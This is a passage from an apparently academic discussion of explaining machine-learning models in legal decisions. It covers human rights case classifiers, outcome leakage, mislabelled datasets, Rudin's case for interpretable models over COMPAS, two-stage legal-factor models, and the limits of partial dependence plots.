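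| Treatment by state officials | police officer, ill treatment, arrest, beaten | +10.2 |
| Prior violation of Article 2 | killing, bullet, weapon, kidnapping | −12.4 |
| Issues of proof | witness, asked, told, incident | −15.2 |
| Sentencing | sentence, life, imprisonment, release | −17.4 |

Some of this matches the law. The Court does not usually treat a long prison sentence as inhuman in itself, so a negative weight for sentencing makes sense. The negative weight for killings and kidnappings also makes sense given how the Court works, though it looks perverse at first. When someone has died, the Court concentrates on Article 2, the right to life, and rarely decides separately whether there was also inhuman treatment. The person whose relative was killed probably could not work that out without a human rights lawyer.

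In 2020 a group at the University of Groningen published a larger study covering nine articles. The study excluded the Court's legal arguments, which sometimes reveal the result. Its linear SVMs averaged 75% accuracy on balanced sets of cases. For Article 6, the model correctly classified 397 of 458 non-violations and 346 of 458 violations. When the group trained on older cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and was lower when the gap between them was longer.

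Chen (2018), in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, criticized an early version of the study, arguing that always guessing "violation" would be more accurate because about 80% of the Court's published cases end that way. On balanced sets the same guess would score only 50%, so the words did carry some information. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (2023), recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and gives a zero to a model that always answers "violation".

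The Groningen group also trained models on only the surnames of the judges who heard each case. These models averaged 65% accuracy. This result does not establish the group's conclusion that the judges on the panel influence the decision to a large extent. The judge from the accused country always sits on the case, so a surname often reveals the country, and it also narrows down the period. The models also had no record of how each judge voted. One Polish judge, Lech Garlicki, had sat on 38 panels that found no violation of Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy) and only six that found one, so his name counted towards "no violation" under that article, although he may have disagreed with every one of those decisions.

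### Why a lawyer may learn little from the weights

The length of the list is the most obvious problem. In legal document review, where lawyers search a company's files for material they must hand over, models commonly use tens of thousands of words and phrases. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, say this makes the models' decisions very difficult to understand. Most of these researchers work for a company whose software highlights passages instead, so they have an interest in making this claim, but it is hard to disagree with. People usually publish only the top 20 or so entries, which do not describe the model exactly because thousands of small weights can together outweigh the large ones.

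Individual weights can also mislead when words occur together. Suppose "prison" and "detainee" have the same value in every case. Only the sum of their weights affects the score, so weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. With the last pair, "detainee" appears to count against a violation. SVM training penalizes large weights, so it would give each word a weight of 1, which makes each look half as important as the idea they share. Real words seldom match perfectly, but n-grams overlap by design. One of the topics for Article 6 contains "criminal procedure", "code criminal" and "code criminal procedure" as separate entries. Grouping terms into topics reduces this problem but loses some detail.

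The weights also ignore grammar. In a bag of words, "failed" has the same weight whether the authorities failed to investigate or the applicant failed to appeal, though those facts help opposite sides. Using a phrase such as "authorities failed to" as a feature would separate them, but it would miss "the authorities, despite repeated requests, failed to", which most readers would count as the same fact.

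The hardest problem is that a word, like the page count in the invented tribunal, can predict the result without being a reason for it. In the Groningen model for Article 2, phrases naming the Chechen Republic counted towards a violation, and phrases naming Bosnia and Herzegovina counted against one. Fragments such as "in case no" and "the court of" also carried weight, for no reason that anyone could identify. Place names can be sensible predictors, although the Court may not find against a state because of its name. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately kept place names in their data because some countries are notorious for violating particular rights, which the judges know too.

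An auditor can still search the list for place names or ethnic groups and know exactly what effect each has, which no one can do with a transformer. Some researchers prefer to have a model identify legal factors first and then predict the outcome from those, to get closer to legal reasons.

### Text written after the decision

A classifier can do extremely well on legal text and still be unable to predict anything. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, studied disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization. A trademark owner who wants a panel to transfer a domain name has to show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the current holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The researchers trained an SVM on 1,133 n-grams of one to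 five words and predicted whether the panel ordered a transfer. It reached an F score of 0.971 and an MCC of 0.815. (The gap between the two suggests that one outcome was much more common than the other.)

Those n-grams came from the panel's own findings, and once a panel has written that the holder acted in bad faith, there is little left to predict. Branting and colleagues had good reason to use this text, because they were looking for wording that could help explain decisions. The score is misleading only if it is read as a forecast of how a new dispute will end.

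Outcome leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that depends on the result. It is obvious in a panel's findings and harder to notice in a section headed "The facts". *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains how the outcome affects the facts section. The parties usually disagree about what happened, and their accounts change as each responds to the other. Witnesses may say something new at the hearing. The court then decides whom to believe, keeps the facts that matter under the rules it has chosen to apply, and writes them up in a way that fits its decision. A lawyer advising a client beforehand has no comparable text. Of the 171 papers reviewed, only 12 used data suitable for predicting decisions.

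Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference on human rights cases. In some cases, the Court sends the government a summary of the applicant's complaint with a list of questions, often years before the judgment. They trained and tested models on these early documents, and then on the facts sections of the judgments in the same cases. The table gives the macro-F1 on each year's cases for models trained on earlier years.

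| Year of judgment | SVM, early document | SVM, judgment | H-BERT, early document | H-BERT, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

H-BERT's score for 2019 fell from 0.92 to 0.64 when it had to use text from before the decision. The researchers could not explain why the results for 2020 were so different. They did rule out the judgments' slightly greater length as the cause of the general pattern, because the SVM did about as well as before when they cut the judgments' facts to the length of the early documents. Slanted writing may not account for the whole gap. The early documents give only the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's reply, so it may contain better information. The cause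 makes no difference to a lawyer who needs a forecast, because neither the judgment's wording nor the extra information exists yet.

The table also helps in choosing between a readable model, the SVM, and a transformer, H-BERT. H-BERT clearly beat the SVM on the judgments in every year except 2020, but the two scored almost the same on the early documents. In this experiment, giving up the SVM's list of word weights brought a clear improvement only in predicting results from the judgments, which nobody needs to do because anyone who has the judgment can look up the result. Newer language models might do better on the early documents, but they would have to be tested on text of that kind.

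Leakage affects explanations as well as scores. The 100 n-grams with the largest weights averaged about 2.5 words in the SVM trained on judgments and 1.4 words in the one trained on early documents, where typical entries were phrases like "public prosecutor" and "minor offences". One possible reason is that the judgments contain stock phrases that go with a particular result, like the giveaways Watson and colleagues found in employment judgments. If so, an exact list of weights would accurately describe how the Court writes up its decisions. A legal historian might find that valuable, but a client who used it to decide what to put in an application could waste a lot of effort.

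### Wrong labels

A model's training labels can also be wrong, and no explanation computed from the model will reveal this. Namazov and colleagues checked a dataset of human rights cases that other researchers had released in 2019 and that became a standard test for legal classifiers. The Court had found no violation in only 652 (18%) of the 3,549 training cases marked "no violation".

Of the rest, 2,612 were inadmissible. The Court may reject an application because the applicant missed a deadline or had not yet tried the courts in their own country. It then does not decide whether anyone violated the applicant's rights. In other cases the Court had found a violation, but the labelling program missed it because the program searched the conclusion for keywords such as "violation" and the Court had worded the finding differently. For example, a conclusion that awards the applicant compensation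 implies a violation even if it doesn't use the word.

A model trained on these labels would learn to separate violations mostly from applications that the Court had refused to examine. It might give terms about deadlines and domestic appeals large weights toward "no violation", which a reader could mistake for strong signs that the state respected the applicant's rights. Every weight would be faithful to the model, and a lawyer might find the list plausible, since applications containing those terms do tend to fail. But the list would not reveal that "no violation" mostly meant the Court had refused to examine the application.

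Researchers disagree about how far to go in removing such cases. Medvedeva and colleagues counted a case as "no violation" if the Court had found it inadmissible on its merits, reasoning that these are the clearest non-violations. That is defensible for a complaint the Court considered and thought hopeless, but not for one that arrived late. Namazov and colleagues excluded all inadmissible cases from their dataset, along with cases that the Court had struck out or had no jurisdiction to hear. This gives cleaner labels, but a model trained on them is of no use to most applicants, since the Court, by these researchers' estimate, rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible.

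A dataset released in 2021 was better, with correct labels on 726 of the 762 training cases marked "no violation". A lawyer who receives an explanation of a raw-text classifier should therefore ask how the developers assigned the labels, and should read some of the cases. A few can be enough to reveal a problem. In the 2019 dataset, the chance that five randomly chosen "no violation" cases would all be labelled correctly was about 1 in 5,000.

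## Whether legal decisions need interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts should stop using models that need a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls such models black boxes. Some are too complicated for anyone to follow, and others are secret because a company owns them. Applied to courts, the argument has four premises:

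1. A court owes the people it affects the real grounds for its decision.
2. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the grounds of a model's output.
3. An interpretable model states those grounds exactly.
4. Choosing an interpretable model costs little or no accuracy.

If all four claims are true, a court that uses a black box gives people a worse explanation without any benefit. Rudin argues at length for the last three. The first comes from procedural law. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, for example, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) connect opaque AI in courtrooms with the worry that people will be unable to contest it.

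### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main legal example is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
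- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. On the Broward County data, Rudin reports, it has similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions to COMPAS.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 33% of cases wrong has a value of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list of ten rules that gets 30% wrong has a value of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the algorithm selects the shorter list. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them without examining them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

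Anyone who reads these rules can see what is wrong with the model. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. It also predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with three. A defence lawyer could challenge the use of sex or the age limits without hiring an expert. Readable rules like these can still be unfair, but someone will probably notice the unfairness.

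The inputs to a short model are also easier to enter correctly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of questionnaires with three entries.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Rudin says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if the company published it, so the obstacle to understanding it is secrecy rather than complexity. Experts also designed COMPAS by hand, so a rule list that matches its accuracy may still be less accurate than the best machine learning models. To compare interpretable models with machine learning, Rudin relies on other studies, which found interpretable and standard machine learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

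### Justifications instead of causes

In *Transparency versus explanation*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) argues that people can explain a decision without revealing how they reached it, and that they regularly do so without describing their thoughts or neurons. A judge's written reasons justify the result in law, and readers don't treat them as an account of the judge's psychology. On this view, an algorithm could remain opaque as long as it produced reasons that made sense to the people asking for them. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues similarly that in administrative law only the quality of the justification matters, because human motivation also "lives in the black box of the human mind".

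This is a serious objection when a system drafts legal reasons and a judge then tests them. It is much weaker for a risk score, which has no legal reasons behind it. The judge has to supply the justification, and can't do that properly without knowing what the score already covers. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that it does will leave seriousness out of the assessment. If a score already counts youth against the defendant, a judge who adds youth as a further risk counts it twice. So even someone who thinks only justifications matter in law has a reason to want to know what caused the score.

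Esposito also has the opposite worry to Rudin's, that machines have to explain "too much and too precisely". Legal reasons are usually ambiguous, which is partly why people can contest them, since the losing side can argue for a different reading. An algorithm's account of its own steps leaves nothing to reinterpret.

If that is right, it is a stronger objection to the three-rule list than to a black box, because "aged 21 to 23" can be read only one way. But precision only stops the defendant from disputing what the rule means. The defendant can still argue that the law forbids the rule, which is easier when the rule is precise. Esposito's claim that machines cannot produce useful ambiguity is also outdated, because current language models easily write vague legal prose.

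### Explanations that are only nearly right

Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, it would be a readable version of the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of finding out.

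Agreement is not enough either, because an explanation can predict a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake. Its journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have produced the same pattern without using race at all. (It could still be unfair. A tool that makes more mistakes about one group harms that group whatever its inputs are.)

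The premise doesn't hold for every post-hoc explanation. In the invented tribunal, a claimant with eight pages and no lawyer would have scored 0.70 with a lawyer. That statement is exactly true, and it would still be true if the model were a black box and someone had found the score by trial and error. Rudin replies that such statements don't help a decision-maker combine the score with facts the model lacks, and that the smallest change that matters differs from person to person. The first point seems right for a judge, but a claimant who wants grounds for an appeal may need only one true statement of this kind, provided the organisation hasn't chosen it to hide something worse.

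In practice, most post-hoc explanations are less exact than that. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, warns that methods such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction, could mislead people about the actual basis of a decision and so deny them due process. *LegalAnalytics*, which sorts appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court by topic, uses LIME to highlight the key passages of each appeal. Dozens of legal experts tested the system and liked it. Their approval is good evidence that the highlights are plausible, but not that they show what the model relied on. The risk is tolerable here because a clerk can read the appeal and check the topic, whereas no one can check a prediction of future crime that way.

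### Interpretable models that nobody can read

The third premise holds only for small models. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that leads to an answer, and textbooks treat it as a standard interpretable model. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, notes that a tree with 10,000 branching points and endpoints is too complex for almost anyone to understand, including machine learning experts.

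González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments*, used 96,163 Spanish judgments to build models that assign each judgment to a category such as contract law or family law, with accuracy well above 90%. They chose a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Lawyers could inspect every tree, but few would read them, so the researchers wrote a program that turns the relevant branches into a sentence listing the terms that explain the classification.

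That sentence is incomplete because the program lists a term only if the judgment contains more of it than some threshold. It omits words whose rarity or absence helped to decide the category. The forest also uses fragments of words. The program drops fragments shorter than four characters and replaces longer ones with a guess at the original word, such as "hipotecario" (mortgage-related) for "hipotec". The result is probably easier to understand than the forest, but it is another approximation. Anyone offering a court an "interpretable" model should state how many rules or weights it has, because the model's type is a poor guide to whether people can understand it.

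### Accuracy on tables and on text

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. The evidence for this kind of data is fairly good. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an interpretable model did equally well.

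Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a limited set of past cases about equally well. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a simple one. That makes a simple model worth looking for, but doesn't guarantee finding one. Having many such models also creates a problem for courts when equally accurate models disagree about a particular defendant. Whoever chose the model has then partly decided the case, and can't justify that choice on grounds of accuracy.

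Text is harder, because a word is rarely a meaningful feature in the way that a prior conviction is. A Boolean search rule is perhaps the most readable text classifier there is. Lawyers already use such rules to search databases. An invented rule for human rights cases might be

("failed to investigate" OR "no effective investigation") AND ("death" OR "ill-treatment")

and it would mark every document that meets the condition. Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification*, built a tool that helps people write these rules by using statistics on which words occur together. The annotator picks the terms, tests the rule and improves it. On four datasets, the rules were more compact and intuitive than the machine learning models, but state-of-the-art models classified the text better.

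So a readable text classifier is sometimes less accurate than an opaque one. In the human rights experiments that used documents written before the decision, however, a linear model and a transformer performed almost equally well. Some tasks have no interpretable substitute. For example, no short list of rules can draft a judgment, so the alternative to a tool like Learned Hand is a draft written by a person.

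Rudin proposes a rule that allows for such differences, under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Courts could adopt the weaker version when they buy software, without waiting for legislation. It would at least force suppliers to try interpretable methods. Rudin thinks many never do, partly because a company can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. Building a good interpretable model also takes expertise in the subject and hard computation, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

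### A stricter standard for criminal cases

Porębski argues that whether a legal decision needs an interpretable model should depend on the branch of law. He divides models into interpretable ones, black boxes with adequate post-hoc explanations, and black boxes without them. He would ban the third type from every court. Civil courts could use the other two, while criminal courts could use only interpretable models.

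Criminal law gets the strictest standard because it can imprison people and exists partly to protect individuals from the state. Civil courts mostly settle disputes about money between private parties, who also have an interest in a quick result. Poland already draws this distinction for online hearings, which it has broadly allowed in civil trials since 2020 but restricted in criminal ones. Porębski adds that criminal courts must resolve doubts in favour of the accused, so the defence could exploit doubts raised by an approximate explanation, which in theory could even lead to an acquittal.

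The idea that higher stakes call for better explanations is hard to dispute, but the division between civil and criminal law is a crude measure of them. *FJL v TGO* was a civil case about where two children would go to school, and most parents would rather pay a criminal fine than lose such a case. The argument about doubt also applies mainly to evidence of guilt. A risk score at sentencing comes after the conviction, so doubt about the score is a reason to ignore it, not to acquit. Still, Porębski's standard would help fill the gap that European data protection law leaves in criminal cases.

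### Predicting legal factors first

Most legal disputes begin as text, so strictly requiring interpretable models would rule out much of what researchers have built. The main compromise is a two-stage model. The first stage, which can be a neural network, predicts from the text which legal factors are present. The second stage predicts the outcome from those factors alone, and should be something a lawyer can read, such as a set of rules.

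Branting starts from the needs of users, mainly people without lawyers and the officials who decide their cases. A step in an explanation helps them only if it has legal meaning or refers to facts of the case, and a weight on a phrase usually does neither.

His worked example is the domain-name disputes from the earlier study, *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*. The design has three levels, with the policy's requirements, such as confusing similarity, at the top. The middle level contains factual features that support or undermine each requirement, for example that the domain name contains the whole trademark, or that it consists of the trademark plus an insult. The bottom level is the text. The system uses a separate model to detect each of the 46 factual features.

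Suppose a company called Norvale complains about the domain name norvale-fraud.com. The first stage might find that the name contains the whole trademark, but find nothing to suggest bad faith. The second stage would then predict that the complaint will fail because Norvale has shown similarity but alleged no fact that indicates bad faith. From this explanation, but not from a list of 1,133 weighted phrases, Norvale could learn to include any email in which the holder offered to sell it the name. The system could also show passages from past cases in which a feature was clearly present, so that users can see what counts as that feature.

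Legal experts can write the features, which is slow. Or annotators can mark the findings in a small sample of decisions, and a program can then find similar sentences in thousands of others. The second method takes less work but only works where decisions set out their findings, so it has the drawback of every model trained on text written after the result.

Branting bases his argument for this design on users' needs, but he does not measure whether the design meets them. He admits that researchers have only anecdotal evidence of what people without lawyers need.

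### Five factors for trademark disputes

Bhambhoria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Low-Resource Legal Decision Making*, tested how much a few factors can predict. They studied trademark cases in the EU's General Court that turned on whether consumers would confuse two brands. Lawyers annotated 525 cases and scored five factors, mostly from 1 (dissimilar) to 5 (identical):

- how similar the goods or services are
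- how similar the trademarks look
- how similar they sound
- how similar their meanings are
- how much attention the relevant consumers pay

The researchers then gave lawyers only the factor scores and asked them to work out the result. The lawyers reached a macro-F1 of about 0.86, which is good evidence that the five readable scores contain most of what decides these cases. The researchers attribute the remaining errors partly to annotators' mistakes and partly to courts that gave unusual weight to one feature or added a late remark that changed the result.

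Two of the lawyers also wrote down their rules. When the goods scored at least 4, one lawyer predicted confusion if the trademarks scored at least 4 for either look or sound, and no confusion if they scored below 2 for either. Two names with very different spellings might score 1 for look and 4 for sound, so both rules would apply if the goods were identical. If the names scored 3 for both look and sound, neither rule would apply. The rules are easy to read, but a judge would still have to decide cases like these.

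Only 426 cases had scores for all five factors, and the researchers kept 160 for testing. Because so few remained for training, they added 2,852 examples based on lower-level trademark decisions, which a program had labelled. The table gives each model's results, averaged over five runs.

| Who or what made the prediction | Information used | Macro-F1 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
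| Lawyers | The annotated factor scores | about 0.86 | – |
| Ordinary transformer | Text | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Factor model | Text and predicted factors | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Factor model, extra examples mixed in at random | Text and predicted factors | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Factor model, extra examples added from easy to hard | Text and predicted factors | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Predicting the factors improved accuracy here and made the results more stable, which supports Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often imaginary. But the input text consisted of sentences about the five factors taken from the judgments themselves. These sentences leak the outcome, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the model would do with only two brand names and a description of the goods.

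Even with these sentences, the predicted factor scores were off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.81 for random scores. An error of 0.75 points can easily turn a 3 into a 4, which is enough to change the result under the first lawyer's rules.

### A legal model of the right to a fair trial

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, used a second stage that contains actual law. With the help of experts, they wrote out the structure of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights as a tree. The state has respected the right to a fair trial only if it satisfies all five issues at the top: general fairness, a public hearing, a reasonable time, the presumption of innocence and minimum rights for the defence. The tree has 18 intermediate factors below these issues, and 34 more specific ones.

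For example, one intermediate factor in the issue of reasonable time is that there were no unreasonable delays. The state satisfies this factor if the applicant caused the delays or if the delays were justified. If neither is true, the factor fails, so the issue fails and there is a violation. A lawyer can follow each step and change any step when the case law changes.

The training labels for the first stage came from 27 final-year law students, who read the Court's legal reasoning and marked which issues and intermediate factors came up in each case. The researchers then trained a separate H-BERT classifier for each of the 57 issues and factors, using only the facts section of 673 cases. The table shows how well these classifiers detected when a factor was relevant.

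| Level | Number of classifiers | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | F1 for relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 5 | 81% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Intermediate factors | 18 | 88% | 89% | 0.37 |
| Specific factors | 34 | 88% | 90% | 0.38 |

At the lower two levels, always answering "irrelevant" would be slightly more accurate than the classifiers. The F1 scores are well above those for random guessing (0.33, 0.16 and 0.15) but still too low to rely on. The classifiers also had an easier task than the tree requires, because they only had to recognise that delay was an issue in a case, not decide whether it was justified.

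The weakness of the first stage matters because the second stage depends on it completely. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* that hand-built legal models reach over 90% accuracy, whereas machine learning rarely exceeds 80%. But the hand-built models need a person to identify the factors first. In the earliest attempt to automate that step, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 70%, because errors in identifying factors compound. If a result depends on five findings, and a classifier gets each one right 90% of the time independently, all five will be right in only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases.

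These figures probably understate what is possible now. Mumford and colleagues cite research suggesting that GPT-4 might match competent human annotators of legal text, and language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so a current model might make a much better first stage. Even with better models, lawyers will still need to write and maintain the tree.

### What stays opaque in a two-stage model

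The first stage is usually still a black box. A trademark owner may learn that the model predicted confusion because it rated two names as similar in sound, but not why it gave that rating. This is less serious because people can check and correct a finding of fact, unlike a single number in an embedding, without knowing how the model produced it. The owner can say the two names aloud, and a judge who disagrees with the rating can change it and see what the second stage then predicts.

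How much this helps depends on the factor. Anyone can see at a glance whether a domain name contains a trademark, but whether a delay was "justified" is a legal judgement, and using a black box to make it settles a large part of the case before the readable stage. Developers who want the decision to be readable should therefore keep the factors as factual as possible and leave the evaluation to the readable stage or to a person. For simple factors, they could use Boolean search rules as the first stage, which would make the whole system readable but lose some accuracy.

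A worse problem arises when the text can affect the outcome without passing through the factors. The trademark model has such a path. It turns the text into one list of numbers and the five predicted factors into another, and then combines them:

combined = s₁ × text + s₂ × factors

The model calculates s₁ and s₂ afresh for each case. In a simplified example, each list is a single number and a positive total means confusion. The text is at +1.0, and the factors are at −1.5, which points firmly against confusion. If the model sets s₁ to 0.9 and s₂ to 0.3, the total is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−1.5) = 0.45, so the model predicts confusion. A lawyer who looked at the five factor scores would see an explanation that points to the opposite result. In a less extreme case, the lawyer would see a convincing explanation that had little to do with the prediction.

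Bhambhoria and colleagues say that the factors help the model decide for the right reasons. They may well help, but the formula doesn't ensure it, and the part that combines the two lists is a neural network that nobody can read. A version that predicted the outcome from the five scores alone would show how much the model depends on the direct path, but their comparison doesn't include one.

Closing the path could make the model somewhat less accurate, since courts sometimes rely on things the five factors don't cover. A developer who keeps it open should run the model both with and without the path and report how often the two versions disagree. A judge could then treat the factor scores as a reasonable guide in cases where the versions agree, and read the file without relying on the scores where they disagree.

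## Partial dependence plots and what they hide

Anyone who can run a model can change one feature and see what happens to the output, even if nobody can read the model itself. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, built the partial dependence plot on this idea. It plots the model's average prediction as a program sets one feature to each of its values in turn, giving a court one curve per feature for the whole model. A judge who receives risk scores, for example, could see how the average score changes with a defendant's age.

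### How to draw the curve

The program starts with a set of past cases, usually the training data, and then follows these steps:

1. Choose a value for the feature, such as eight pages.
2. Give every case that value and leave its other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and average the predictions.
4. Repeat with the next value, and join the averages with a line.

As a formula, the height of the curve at the value v is

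PD(v) = [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, c_N)] / N

Here f is the model, N is the number of cases, and c₁ stands for all the other features of the first case.

The method works on any model, including neural networks, because it uses only inputs and outputs. This helps in disputes about trade secrets, since an expert could draw the curves for a tool like COMPAS without seeing its weights, as long as the company let the expert run it. A curve with five points from 1,000 past cases takes 5,000 runs. A court should prefer its own expert to the company's, because whoever controls a model can make post-hoc explanations of it look innocent. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which is about explanations of single decisions, argues that an organisation has a motive to do this when the recipient may use the explanation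 against it.

For a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's weight, so anyone who has the weights doesn't need the plot. The plots are more helpful when a feature's effect changes direction or levels off, which a single weight can't express. In a model trained on data from 30,162 people in the 1994 US census, for instance, the predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 rises with age until about 50 and then declines.

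There is little evidence about how well these plots work on legal data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) mentions one criminal justice study, in which Berk and Bleich used the plots on models for settings where some mistakes are worse than others. Most of what researchers know about the plots comes from simulations and data on other subjects.

### A flat curve for a model that uses page counts

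In the invented tribunal, half of the claimants at every statement length have a lawyer, so each point on the curve for length is the average of the two scores in its row.

| Pages | Score with a lawyer | Score without a lawyer | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

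The curve is flat at 0.50, even though going from no pages to eight raises a represented claimant's score by 0.40 and lowers an unrepresented claimant's by the same amount. A judge who saw only this plot would wrongly conclude that the model ignores page counts.

The plot for representation is also flat, because claimants with and without a lawyer both average 0.50 across the five lengths. An auditor who had a plot for every feature would see two flat lines and might think the model gave everybody 0.50, when its scores run from 0.30 to 0.70.

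The cause is an interaction, which means that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Friedman acknowledged the problem from the start, describing the average as a useful summary only if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on other features. When a model's output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, the curve describes the feature's effect completely.

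One remedy is to plot interacting features together. A joint plot of length and representation would reproduce the table's two score columns, which are the entire model. But someone has to know which features to pair. An expert could check all 36 pairs of the PSA's nine factors in an afternoon, whereas the 130 or more pieces of information behind a COMPAS score form over 8,000 pairs.

### One line for each claimant

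Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting each case's predictions separately instead of averaging them across cases. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves.

In the tribunal model, every represented claimant has the same line, rising from 0.30 at no pages to 0.70 at eight. The line for unrepresented claimants falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The two lines form an X, crossing at four pages, and the flat average runs through the middle. A claimant with eight pages and no lawyer can also find their own line on the plot and see that length counted against them.

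The same thing happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled a depression treatment trial, using data from 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, suggesting that the choice made no difference, but the lines for individual patients crossed. Depending on the patient, changing the treatment moved the predicted score by up to three points in either direction on a standard depression scale, which is enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

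With thousands of cases, the lines overlap and become hard to read. It helps to draw only a sample of them, and to shift them to start from the same point so that differences in slope stand out. Colouring the lines by a feature can show what separates the rising ones from the falling ones, but only if someone picks the right feature. An expert who coloured the tribunal's lines by type of claim would learn that length affects claimants differently, but not why.

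### Averages over claimants who do not exist

Suppose now that claimants with lawyers file only six or eight pages, and those without file none or two. Half of claimants still have lawyers, each group splits evenly between its two lengths, and the model's formula stays the same. Claimants without a lawyer then score 0.70 if they file no pages and 0.60 if they file two. Those with a lawyer score 0.60 if they file six pages and 0.70 if they file eight.

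The partial dependence plot still shows 0.50 at every length, a score that no claimant receives. The program calculates the point at eight pages by setting every claimant's length to eight pages and averaging the predictions. Represented claimants then score 0.70, which they do receive in practice, but the others score 0.30, although none of them has ever filed more than two pages. Half of the predictions in the average are for claimants who do not exist at every length that occurs, and all of them are at four pages, which no claimant files.

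This can happen whenever features are correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, which a related method would test on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. Age also limits how long a person's criminal record can be, so a program that sets every defendant's age to 18 will create 18-year-olds with 20 years of convictions and include their scores in the average.

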